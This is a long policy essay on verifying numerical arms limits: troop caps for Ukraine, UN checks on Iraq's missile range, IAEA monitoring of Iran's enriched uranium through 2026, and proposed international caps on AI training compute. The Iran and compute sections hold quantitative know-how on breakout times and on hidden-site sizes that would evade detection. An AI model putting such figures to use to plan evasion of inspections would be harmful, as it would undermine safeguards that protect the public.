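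President Volodymyr Zelensky published the 20-point draft after talks with American officials. He had put Ukraine's forces at about 880,000 in January 2025. From that level, a limit of 800,000 would be a cut of about 9%, 600,000 a cut of 32% and Russia's 2022 figure a cut of 90%. But Ukraine might not be able to afford 800,000 soldiers in peacetime, in which case that cap would barely constrain it. Russia's 2022 limits would have required very deep cuts and, like the Versailles limits, would have bound only one side.

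The proposals are much less specific about verification than about numbers. The 2022 drafts concentrated on which countries would guarantee Ukraine's security and whether Russia could veto their help. The 28-point plan would have put a "Peace Council" under President Trump in charge of monitoring, with sanctions for violations. The December draft kept a council under Trump and added satellite-based monitoring of the front line. Satellites could detect an attack but could not be used to distinguish a Ukrainian force of 800,000 soldiers from one of 900,000. None of these texts included anything like the CFE Treaty's inspection quotas.

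By the end of December 2025, Ukraine and the United States had largely agreed on a figure of 800,000 troops for Ukraine's armed forces, but Russia had not accepted the draft. Talks among the three countries in Abu Dhabi early in 2026 ended without a signed agreement. The draft has Ukraine keep its armed forces at 800,000 but doesn't define which services count. Russia could read that as a ceiling that includes the National Guard and border guards, while Ukraine could read it as permission to keep an army of that size in addition to them.

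## Iraq's missile range and Iran's enriched uranium, 1991 to 2026

The strongest check in the proposals for Ukraine was satellite monitoring of the front line. Iraq accepted inspectors with much wider powers under duress in 1991, and Iran did so by agreement in 2015. Those powers included placing cameras inside factories. In each country, the inspectors documented breaches of a numerical limit and stopped work when other governments went to war with that country.

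### Checking a range of 150 kilometres

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The UN Security Council's ceasefire resolution, *S/RES/687 (1991)*, cites Iraq's use of ballistic missiles in unprovoked attacks as the reason for restricting them. It required Iraq to give up every ballistic missile with a range of more than 150 km, and the parts and factories for making them. A missile with a range of 150 km could reach Kuwait from Iraqi territory but not Israel.

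The resolution limited the range of Iraq's missiles but not their number. Iraq could therefore lawfully keep its engineers, workshops and test stands working on shorter-range missiles, much as Seeckt had kept his officers and sergeants together in a small army.

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created to disarm Iraq, supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles. Iraq secretly destroyed many more on its own in the summer of 1991, and the inspectors spent years checking the wreckage and paperwork. By 1997 they had accounted for 817 of the 819 Scuds that the Soviet Union had supplied. The Soviet figure gave them a baseline that did not depend on Iraq's word, an advantage the Allied commissions in Germany never had.

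To prevent new production, UNSCOM set up long-term monitoring, which Iraq refused to accept until November 1993. Iraq declared its missile sites and equipment every six months. Cameras watched important machines and engine test stands, and inspectors attended flight tests. They also put tags on permitted missiles so they would notice if one was secretly taken to a workshop. UNSCOM's successor continued the practice. The IAEA describes a team in 2003 that removed tags from anti-aircraft missiles due for maintenance and tagged others that had returned from it.

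A limit on range might seem as easy to check as a ban, since one flight beyond 150 km proves a breach. But a hundred shorter flights prove little, because a crew can add weight, load less fuel or shut the engine off early. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the maximum range of a ballistic missile is roughly

R = v² / g

where v is its speed when the engine stops and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A range of 150 km needs about 1,210 metres per second. Ten per cent more speed gives a range of just over 180 km, so a modest improvement in the engine or a lighter warhead can take a lawful missile well past the limit.

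The inspectors therefore restricted designs as well as flights. In 1994 UNSCOM told Iraq to keep missile diameters below 600 mm, and in 1997 it prohibited the use of engines from certain anti-aircraft missiles in ballistic missiles. Monitors also limited the machines that mix solid fuel to 210 litres, which made a breach harder even when nobody was watching the factory. According to UNMOVIC's *Fifteenth quarterly report* (2003), the limit meant that one motor for Iraq's Al Fatah missile needed five batches of fuel, and Iraq had trouble making such motors properly, largely because its raw materials varied in quality.

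Iraq kept trying to get around the missile range limit despite monitoring. The Washington Institute describes a secret Iraqi missile, based on the Soviet SA-2 anti-aircraft missile, that failed every flight test. In the autumn of 1995, Jordan seized 115 gyroscopes and accelerometers for missile guidance on their way from Moscow to Iraq. George reports in the aviation press that Iraq first denied trying to buy them, then admitted that some of the shipment had reached Baghdad.

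Inspectors had a harder time with biological weapons, which Iraq could make in buildings with civilian uses. UNSCOM visited the Al-Hakam plant in the early 1990s and found no conclusive evidence of weapons work there. Iraq did not admit to producing biological agents in bulk until July 1995, after inspectors had traced its purchases of bacterial growth media through its suppliers. That August, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the arms programmes, defected, and Iraq then admitted that it had put the agents in weapons.

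### The missile Iraq built after 1998

UNSCOM withdrew its staff on 16 December 1998, after reporting that Iraq was still obstructing it. American and British aircraft began four days of bombing that night. US officials thought the strikes had set back Iraq's missile programme by a year or two. Inspectors did not return for almost four years.

In that time Iraq replaced its permitted Al Samoud missile with the Al Samoud 2, which was 760 mm in diameter instead of 500 mm. It imported about 380 SA-2 engines outside the UN's trade controls and took more from about 180 of its own missiles. Both the new missile's engine and its diameter broke rules UNSCOM had set in the 1990s. UNMOVIC also found that work on solid-fuel missiles had advanced substantially since late 1998.

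The inspectors returned in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. They now worked for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. In December Iraq handed over a declaration that included its own test results. *Iraqi Missiles Reported to Exceed U.N. Limits*, a news report from February 2003, says Blix told diplomats that the Al Samoud 2 had exceeded the limit in 13 of 40 tests. American intelligence analysts put the figure at 13 of 23. The longest flight was 183 km. The analysts had thought a wider missile might reach 300 km, but lowered their estimate after reading the Iraqi data.

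Iraq replied that the test missiles had flown without their full equipment. This was a serious argument, because lighter missiles fly farther. UNMOVIC put the question to experts from seven countries, including Russia, China and the United States, who worked from the design data. Blix told the Security Council in *Report by Hans Blix* that the experts had unanimously concluded that both versions of the missile could exceed 150 km. The missile was therefore illegal regardless of what it had carried in the tests. The experts needed more information to decide about the Al Fatah, which had a stated range of 144 km.

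Iraq began destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles under supervision on 1 March 2003, the deadline Blix had set. The IAEA (2003) reported joint UN figures of 55 missiles and 28 warheads destroyed by 11 March, and its later update (IAEA, 2003) gave totals of 72 missiles and 47 warheads on 17 March. Inspectors left Iraq the next day, and the invasion began on 20 March.

UNMOVIC confirms that Iraq had not finished destroying the missiles, but it is less clear how many remained. The encyclopedia article *Al Samoud 2* quotes an account in which a former senior official at the missile company said it had built about 20 more in the first three months of 2003, despite an order to stop. If he was right, Iraq was making the missiles in one place while destroying them in another, but the claim depends on his memory alone.

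In 2004, after the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported that Iraq had designed three ballistic missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 km. None had gone into production, and the confirmed breach of the missile limit was 33 km. UNMOVIC's inspectors had been right about what Iraq was manufacturing but had found no evidence of these designs. The group found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, the main danger the American government had cited to justify the invasion.

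### How three limits gave a year's warning

Iran's programme raised a different measurement problem. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising that share. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and weapons about 90%.

The agreement that Iran reached in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, known as the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), set three main limits:

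- Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, for 15 years.
- It could hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, which contains 202.8 kg of uranium. This limit also lasted 15 years.
- It could enrich with no more than 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, the IR-1 type, for 10 years. It had installed about 19,000 centrifuges before the agreement.

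Barack Obama's administration said Iran would have needed two or three months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb before the limits, and at least a year under them. This period, called breakout time, covers only producing the uranium. Building a weapon would take additional time.

Enrichment gets easier as it proceeds, so uranium enriched to 60% has already been through almost all the work needed to reach weapons grade. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are U-235. To reach 3.67% U-235, the centrifuges must remove roughly 806 of the other atoms. Removing another 182 raises the share of U-235 to 60%, and removing about four more brings the uranium to weapons grade.

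Engineers measure this effort in separative work units. The work needed to turn an amount F of feed into P of product and T of waste is

S = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

and p, t and f are the shares of U-235 in each. The IAEA uses 25 kg of U-235 as its yardstick for one weapon, which is 27.8 kg of uranium at 90%. The table assumes that each IR-1 centrifuge does 0.9 units of work a year and that Iran loses no time rearranging its machines.

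| Limits in force | Time to enrich enough for one weapon |
|---|---|
| All three | About 12 months |
| No limit on the stockpile | About 4 months |
| No limit on centrifuges (19,000 IR-1s running) | About 3 months |
| Permitted amount of uranium, but at 20% | About 3 weeks |
| Permitted amount of uranium, but at 60% | About 5 days |

With all three limits in place, the permitted stock would supply less than a quarter of the feed for one weapon. Iran would have to make the rest from natural uranium with only 5,060 centrifuges. Without the cap on the stock, it could start with uranium that had already been through most of the enrichment process. Each limit depended on the others, so relaxing any one of them would eliminate most of the one-year breakout time.

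Critics of the official estimate included David Albright, an American physicist who runs a research institute on nuclear proliferation. He thought breakout might take closer to seven months if Iran quickly reinstalled the more advanced centrifuges that the agreement had put in storage. The estimates differed on how fast Iran could reverse its concessions, which could not be determined by measuring its uranium stock.

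IAEA inspectors had daily access to the enrichment plants, and instruments on the pipes measured enrichment continuously. Cameras and electronic seals covered stored centrifuges. The agency also tracked uranium from the mines onward and monitored the workshops that made centrifuge parts, much as American monitors had once counted missiles leaving the factory at Votkinsk. Inspectors were therefore watching the sources of both the uranium and the centrifuges that a hidden enrichment plant would have needed.

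Iran also applied its Additional Protocol, which let inspectors visit undeclared places, and modified Code 3.1. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), that rule requires a state to supply design information once it decides to build a nuclear facility. Under the older rule, a state could normally wait until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive.

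### Breaches in front of the inspectors

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year, then began to break them one at a time, usually announcing each step in advance.

| Date | What Iran or others did | Inspection at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2018 | The United States withdrew | Full |
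| 1 July 2019 | Iran's stock reached 205 kg, against a limit of 202.8 kg | Full; IAEA confirmed it that day |
| 8 July 2019 | Iran enriched above 3.67% | Full; IAEA confirmed it that day |
| November 2020 | Iran began enriching with advanced centrifuges in the main hall at Natanz, in addition to its permitted IR-1s | Full |
| January 2021 | Iran began enriching to 20% | Full |
| 23 February 2021 | Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1 and ended access to centrifuge workshops | Reduced |
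| April 2021 | Iran began enriching to 60% | Reduced |
| June 2022 | Iran removed 27 IAEA cameras after the agency's board criticised it | Reduced further |
| 13 June 2025 | Israel began bombing Iran | None |

Inspectors immediately reported the first breach, which exceeded the stockpile limit by only about 1%. In mid-February 2021, a week before Iran cut back their access, they measured a stock of 2,968 kg, more than 14 times the limit. Detection worked very well, but Iran wanted the breaches to be seen. Its government had accepted the limits in exchange for sanctions relief. It described the breaches as a reversible response to losing that relief, and hoped they would persuade Europe to restore it.

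The United States had already imposed its heaviest economic penalties while Iran was complying, so it had few left to threaten when Iran stopped. This is an unusual case of Iklé's point about what follows detection. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran's breakout time had fallen from about 12 months to about 12 days.

### Losing track of centrifuges, then of uranium

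Inspectors kept continuity of knowledge in Iran by measuring a stock once and then using cameras, seals and records to track everything added or removed. As in Korea, they could not fill a gap in this record afterwards.

If a workshop can make up to 100 centrifuges a month and the cameras are off for ten months, the owner may have gained up to 1,000 machines. Restoring the cameras stops this uncertainty from growing but doesn't reduce it. To reduce it, inspectors would have to reconstruct production from purchase records, raw materials and interviews, some of which the owner could falsify.

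The IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuges years before it lost track of the uranium. It has not had access to the centrifuge workshops since February 2021 and says it cannot give any figure for Iran's current centrifuge inventory. Cameras in the workshops kept recording for a while, but Iran withheld the footage and removed the cameras in 2022. Inspectors continued to visit the declared enrichment plants, so they could track the uranium until June 2025.

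As a result, inspectors had a detailed estimate of the stock on the day the bombing began. It totaled 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, about 49 times the 2015 limit, including 440.9 kg enriched to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material directly and estimated the rest from past operating records. The 60% material was enough for ten weapons, at 25 kg of U-235 each, if Iran enriched it further.

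### Sanctions that a veto could not stop

The IAEA can report a breach but cannot punish one. In 2006 its board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions over the next four years. The 2015 agreement suspended the sanctions and created an unusual procedure for restoring them, which diplomats called snapback.

Any party to the agreement could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Russia could have vetoed new sanctions to protect Iran, but under this procedure a Western permanent member could restore the old ones by vetoing the resolution. The United States tried to use the procedure in 2020, but most Council members said it had lost the right by leaving the agreement.

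Britain, France and Germany began the procedure on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it was due to expire. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won four of the nine votes it needed. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, but Iran, Russia and China denied that their return was legally valid.

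Snapback reimposed the sanctions as intended, but it did not restore inspection. On 9 September Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had signed an agreement in Cairo with Iran's foreign minister on how inspectors could return to all declared sites. Iranian officials declared it void after the sanctions came back, and Iran formally ended it on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution demanding information about the uranium. Snapback could be used only once, and Iran had little reason to negotiate over sanctions that were already in force.

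On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board returned to the ordinary route and reported Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. The board had found on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing, that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, because it had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* notes that the board put off the report three times. Russia and China, which can veto any new penalty, both voted against it. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told AFP that the referral was "an exercise in futility" (*IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026).

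Iran says the whole complaint arises from the attacks. In Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman argues that Iran closed its facilities because the United States and Israel had bombed them. That explains much of what has happened since June 2025, but it doesn't explain the uranium traces or why Iran withdrew access in 2021.

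### What the IAEA knew by December 2026

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. An Iranian law suspending cooperation with the IAEA took effect on 2 July. Inspectors later returned, and by November they had visited many of the facilities that the attacks had not hit, according to the IAEA (2025).

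In early February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog calls on Iran to cooperate 'constructively'* (2026) quotes a report of 27 February, which said that the loss of continuity of knowledge needed attention "with the utmost urgency". On 28 February the United States and Israel began a second, longer campaign, and inspections stopped again.

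In June, the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the IAEA expected to resume inspections, but AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported Iran's response that they would resume only after a final deal. Since February, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, one of the sites that house Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities.

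Most of the 60% uranium probably survived. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* says the IAEA and Western powers believe most of it is intact, and The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* says the agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site. These are judgements about where the material was and what the bombs could reach. According to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, Grossi said on 18 November 2026 that the agency could not say where the nuclear material was or what had happened to it.

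On 12 June 2025, Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has ever seen. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Iran says that this plant was also attacked, but the agency can't check that without knowing where the plant is.

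Iran's conditions for inspections have changed. After the first attacks it cited danger and contamination at the bombed sites, and the Cairo agreement dealt with those concerns. Grossi says it now insists on a broader political settlement first. Deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi said in November that inspectors would have no access until the war had permanently ended, and suggested that they wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked. The accusation is self-serving, but an accurate report of which tunnels survived would help anyone planning another strike, so the old objection that inspection amounts to espionage is stronger here than it was in Khrushchev's day.

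By late November the two sides were no closer to agreement. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand to see bombed or threatened facilities unless it condemned the attacks, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections*. Public sources show no inspection of the damaged sites by December 2026.

### What bombing can and cannot enforce

The best argument for force is that inspections were recording the growth of Iran's stock without slowing it. The IAEA put Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium at 408.6 kg on 17 May 2025 and 440.9 kg on 13 June. At that rate Iran was adding enough for another weapon roughly every five weeks, in plants that inspectors were visiting. Sanctions and repeated critical resolutions had not stopped it. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that, after the strikes, Iranian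 officials said enrichment had stopped because of the damage. In October 2026 Grossi said he had seen no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

The argument against the attacks is that they stopped the inspections that could show whether Iran's uranium stock was growing. In an IAEA statement (2025), Grossi described the suspension of inspections after the June attacks as "inevitable" and complete. Iran had already restricted access for four years, so the gap in knowledge about its centrifuges existed before the bombing, but the bombing caused the more dangerous gap in knowledge about its uranium.

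That gap matters because Iran would need few centrifuges to enrich its 60% uranium to weapons grade. Producing enough for one bomb takes about 62 separative work units, little more than 1% of the work needed when starting from natural uranium. An advanced Iranian centrifuge does perhaps five units a year, so about 170 of them, a single cascade, could do this in a month. The strikes wrecked plants with many thousands of centrifuges, but if Iran retains the uranium and one small hidden workshop, they lengthened its breakout time much less than the damage suggests. Satellite images showing no rebuilding at Natanz cannot rule out such a workshop.

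Iraq provides better evidence for threatening force than for using it. The bombing of December 1998 damaged missile factories, but Iraq then built a missile that exceeded the range limit while no inspectors were in the country. The threat of invasion in 2002 brought inspectors back and led Iraq to destroy 72 missiles in 17 days. The invasion then ended any further risk from the government's missiles by removing the government, but it took an enormous toll in lives and money. Such threats also depend on governments believing that they can avoid attack by complying, and the invasion weakened that belief because Iraq was attacked while it was destroying missiles as inspectors had ordered.

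Force can therefore destroy what a cap limits, and the threat of force can get inspectors access, but neither can establish how much is left. Even if a settlement readmitted inspectors to Iran, they would find the uranium hard to count. Furlong, in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*, reports that former officials expect verification after so long a gap to be slow and to depend heavily on how much access inspectors get. Inspectors would have to recover containers from damaged tunnels, measure their contents and compare the total with the June 2025 estimate. By the IAEA's yardstick, about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60% is enough for one weapon. If the new count was 10% short, Iran might say that the missing material was under the rubble, and the inspectors might be unable to prove otherwise.

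## Proposals to cap compute since 2023: units, chip counts and hidden sites

The 2015 agreement limited both Iran's centrifuges and the uranium they produced. Proposals to limit compute, or computing power, can likewise cap the number of machines or their output. Developers create an AI model in a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The size of a run is the number of basic calculations it performs, called floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip's speed is the number of these operations it performs each second (FLOP/s).

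Supporters of these limits worry about what a finished model could do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they would prefer to limit abilities but settle for limiting compute because it is fairly easy to define and measure. More capable models have generally needed more compute to train, although better methods keep reducing the amount needed to reach a given level of ability.

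Few firms can make the hardware, which is useful for a cap on compute, as it was for limits on battleships. A large run needs thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC needs for them. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips require. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China is building its own supply chain, so production may not stay so concentrated.

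### What the limit would count

A limit on FLOP per training run caps the number of calculations used to train one model. It is the closest measure to what the proposals are meant to prevent, but satellites can't observe it and inspectors can't infer it from the hardware alone. It also needs counting rules. Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so a developer might argue that each operation on them should count as half. Scher and colleagues would count the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. They would also set a lower cap on further training of existing models, because people have already downloaded many powerful ones and could improve them.

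A limit on processing rate restricts the FLOP/s of a data centre or a group of linked chips. Inspectors can calculate this rate from the number and type of chips, whether or not the machines are running. A limit on the chip stock restricts how much hardware a party holds. Because chips differ in speed, proposals count them in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a chip twice as fast counts as two. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let its governing council limit annual chip production, but it does not set a ceiling for each country.

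A limit on FLOP per run restricts one use of chips. Other limits on use could allow data centres to run existing models but not train new ones, or restrict how much computing they provide to certain customers.

Proposals of this kind go back at least to 2023, when Yonadav Shavit suggested monitoring compute to verify rules on large training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight later sets of proposals, four of which specify thresholds. Besides the draft by Scher and colleagues, these are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025. The figures below come from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison.

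| Proposal | Training runs prohibited above | Processing rate prohibited above | Licensing or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | None listed | 10^22 FLOP, or 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None listed | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP/s |

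The strictest and loosest proposed limits on a training run differ by a factor of a thousand. Developers were already exceeding the lowest, 10^24 FLOP, when Scher and colleagues proposed it. They estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more compute by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at about 3×10^24. In Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's terms it is a deep limit, because developers would have to give up something they were already doing. Scher and colleagues compare it to the Washington Naval Treaty, which made navies scrap ships.

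### How long a hidden site would need

Suppose a government or company secretly keeps n chips, each of which performs r useful operations a second. The time it needs to reach a limit of C operations is

T = C / (n × r)

Chips rarely run at full speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data. The table uses an assumed rate of 4×10^14 useful FLOP/s for each H100, about 40% of the chip's maximum.

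| H100s at the hidden site | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

The lower the limit, the smaller the sites inspectors must be able to find. Reaching 10^24 FLOP within a year takes about 80 H100s. At the 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16, they would cost about $2.5 million, which many companies and universities could afford. Reaching 10^25 in a year takes about 800 chips. Violating the 10^27 limit would take about 79,000, costing roughly $2.5 billion, so far fewer parties could attempt it and they would have much more to hide.

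Scher and colleagues would let clusters of up to 16 chips go unregistered. A 16-chip cluster could pass their monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days but would need five years to reach the prohibited level. The rule spares hobbyists and small laboratories from registering, while making a forbidden run on a single unregistered cluster impractically slow. Five owners who pooled such clusters could finish in a year, so the draft counts chips that work together as one cluster, even if they are in different buildings.

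These times depend on the assumed speed. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the maximum rate, which is about two and a half times as fast, and calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in two years. Inspectors would be wise to plan for the faster speed, because a violator will use whatever arithmetic works.

The limits on processing rate would slow a long run further. If Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10^19 FLOP/s applies to the maximum speed of a single site, it allows about 10,000 H100s, which would take eight years to reach the limit of 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's higher rate limit allows ten times as many chips, which could reach that total in 9.5 months.

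### The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues

The draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is the fullest of these designs, with treaty articles, definitions and a timetable. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, a likely cause of human extinction. They want to stop its development, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to control it, and they acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to do this.

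The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto decisions by its technical body. Developers could freely train models below 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and the prohibited level of 10^24, they would have to submit their code and data beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. This would reveal far more than New START, which let inspectors count warheads under covers. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that governments would resist it, especially at military data centres. The draft lets sensitive sites rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less access. That might persuade armed forces and intelligence agencies to consent, but the organisations best able to run a secret project would also be inspected less closely.

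Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. This baseline declaration would list the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers, and countries would update it at least every 90 days. They would also have to house all these clusters in monitored facilities within the same 120 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of smaller clusters would move their chips into shared facilities and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

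Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval, so that inspectors could keep an unbroken record of them. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. Iraq's secret destruction of its own missiles in 1991 shows why inspectors need to certify destruction.

Inspectors would also track new chips from the factories that make the processors and memory, through packaging and assembly, to a monitored data centre. American monitors at Votkinsk watched missiles leave one factory, whereas these inspectors would follow parts through several companies and countries. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Sales would normally be allowed only between members. Even between members, sales of chipmaking equipment would need the governing council's unanimous approval, because a country might join,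 build factories and then leave.

Much of this production takes place in Taiwan, which could not easily sign a treaty led by China. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the paper suggests copying that arrangement. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips, since either would weaken a fixed limit.

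An appendix sets out when authorities should have found clusters of different sizes. The last column gives the longest time a cluster in each group would need for a prohibited run, at the speed the paper assumes.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Authorities find it by | Longest time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| More than 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| More than 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
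| More than 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The deadlines follow the same reasoning as the IAEA's rule that detection time should match conversion time. They are least convincing for the biggest sites, since 100,000 H100s could complete a prohibited run in under three hours. The paper expects intelligence agencies to know where those sites are before the agreement begins. The appendix allows two years to locate some clusters, but the treaty text gives governments 120 days to locate every covered cluster. A government acting in good faith could easily miss the legal deadline, as Chayes and Chayes would predict of a treaty that asks for large changes quickly.

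### Finding chips that nobody declared

In their July 2026 study, Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory divide verification into three problems: stopping monitored chips from being used to break the agreement, stopping new chips from reaching unmonitored owners, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They consider the first manageable because inspectors could, as a last resort, shut off power to a monitored site. The second looks manageable while so few factories can make the chips. They expect finding hidden chips to become unsolvable first as the limit falls, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings.

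Two of the four proposals with thresholds, those by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre, contain no measures for finding hidden sites, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's classification. This omission is serious in Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal because a violator could reach its limit of 10^25 FLOP in a year with about 800 chips.

Sales records provide one way to search for hidden chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry, estimated that there were 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that owned them. The other 4.5 million included about 1.1 million that it attributed to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for, though this figure is their judgement rather than a count.

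Even a very good inventory could miss enough chips for a violation. If inspectors accounted for 99.9% of 20.2 million chips, they would still be missing about 20,000, enough for two sites of 10,000. Knowing who owns chips is also not enough to locate them. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house just 15% or so of the world's stock, although it looked only for large ones.

If inspectors could track all new chip production, nobody could add to a secret stock, so inspectors would only have to find the chips hidden before tracking began. AI chips usually last only a few years, so a hidden stock would become less of a problem over time, unlike enriched uranium, which Iran can keep almost indefinitely.

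Satellite images offer another way to search for hidden sites. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat. It therefore needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Smaller sites are harder to spot. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller, because millions of American businesses use as much power as 100 H100s.

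Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW. The direct evidence is thin, as it comes from a single program that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite pictures. In his test, the program recognised every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which used 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Because the test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, the program's real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Its results on known data centres also don't show how many factories and warehouses it would wrongly flag in a worldwide search. The argument from cooling equipment supports a similar figure, and Scher and colleagues independently guess that intelligence services could find sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents. But Koopmanschap and Barten say the test does not establish the smallest site that anyone could detect, since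 intelligence agencies may have better methods.

The 10 MW figure also assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. A government that disguised a site could suppress some of the usual signs, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They consider the upper end of that range difficult to conceal and describe their whole estimate as very uncertain. Informants might expose such a project, since many people would have to build and run it.

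Looser compute limits are much easier to verify. A violator would need about 79,000 H100s to exceed 10^27 FLOP within a year, and satellites should find that many unless the owner has gone to great lengths to hide them. Exceeding 10^24 FLOP in the same time takes only about 80, too few for a satellite to identify, so inspectors would depend almost entirely on sales records, informants and registration.

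### Smuggling as a test of chip accounting

Since October 2022 the US government has barred companies from selling China the most advanced chips. These export controls are a partial test of whether anyone can keep track of chips. Tracking them is harder than it would be under a treaty because China has no duty to help enforce American law, but easier because most of the known smugglers are private dealers rather than a state running a secret project.

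Scher and colleagues say smugglers have probably moved between 100,000 and one million H100 chips into China. The tenfold range shows how little outsiders know about the smuggling. Even 100,000 chips would be enough for ten sites of 10,000 each.

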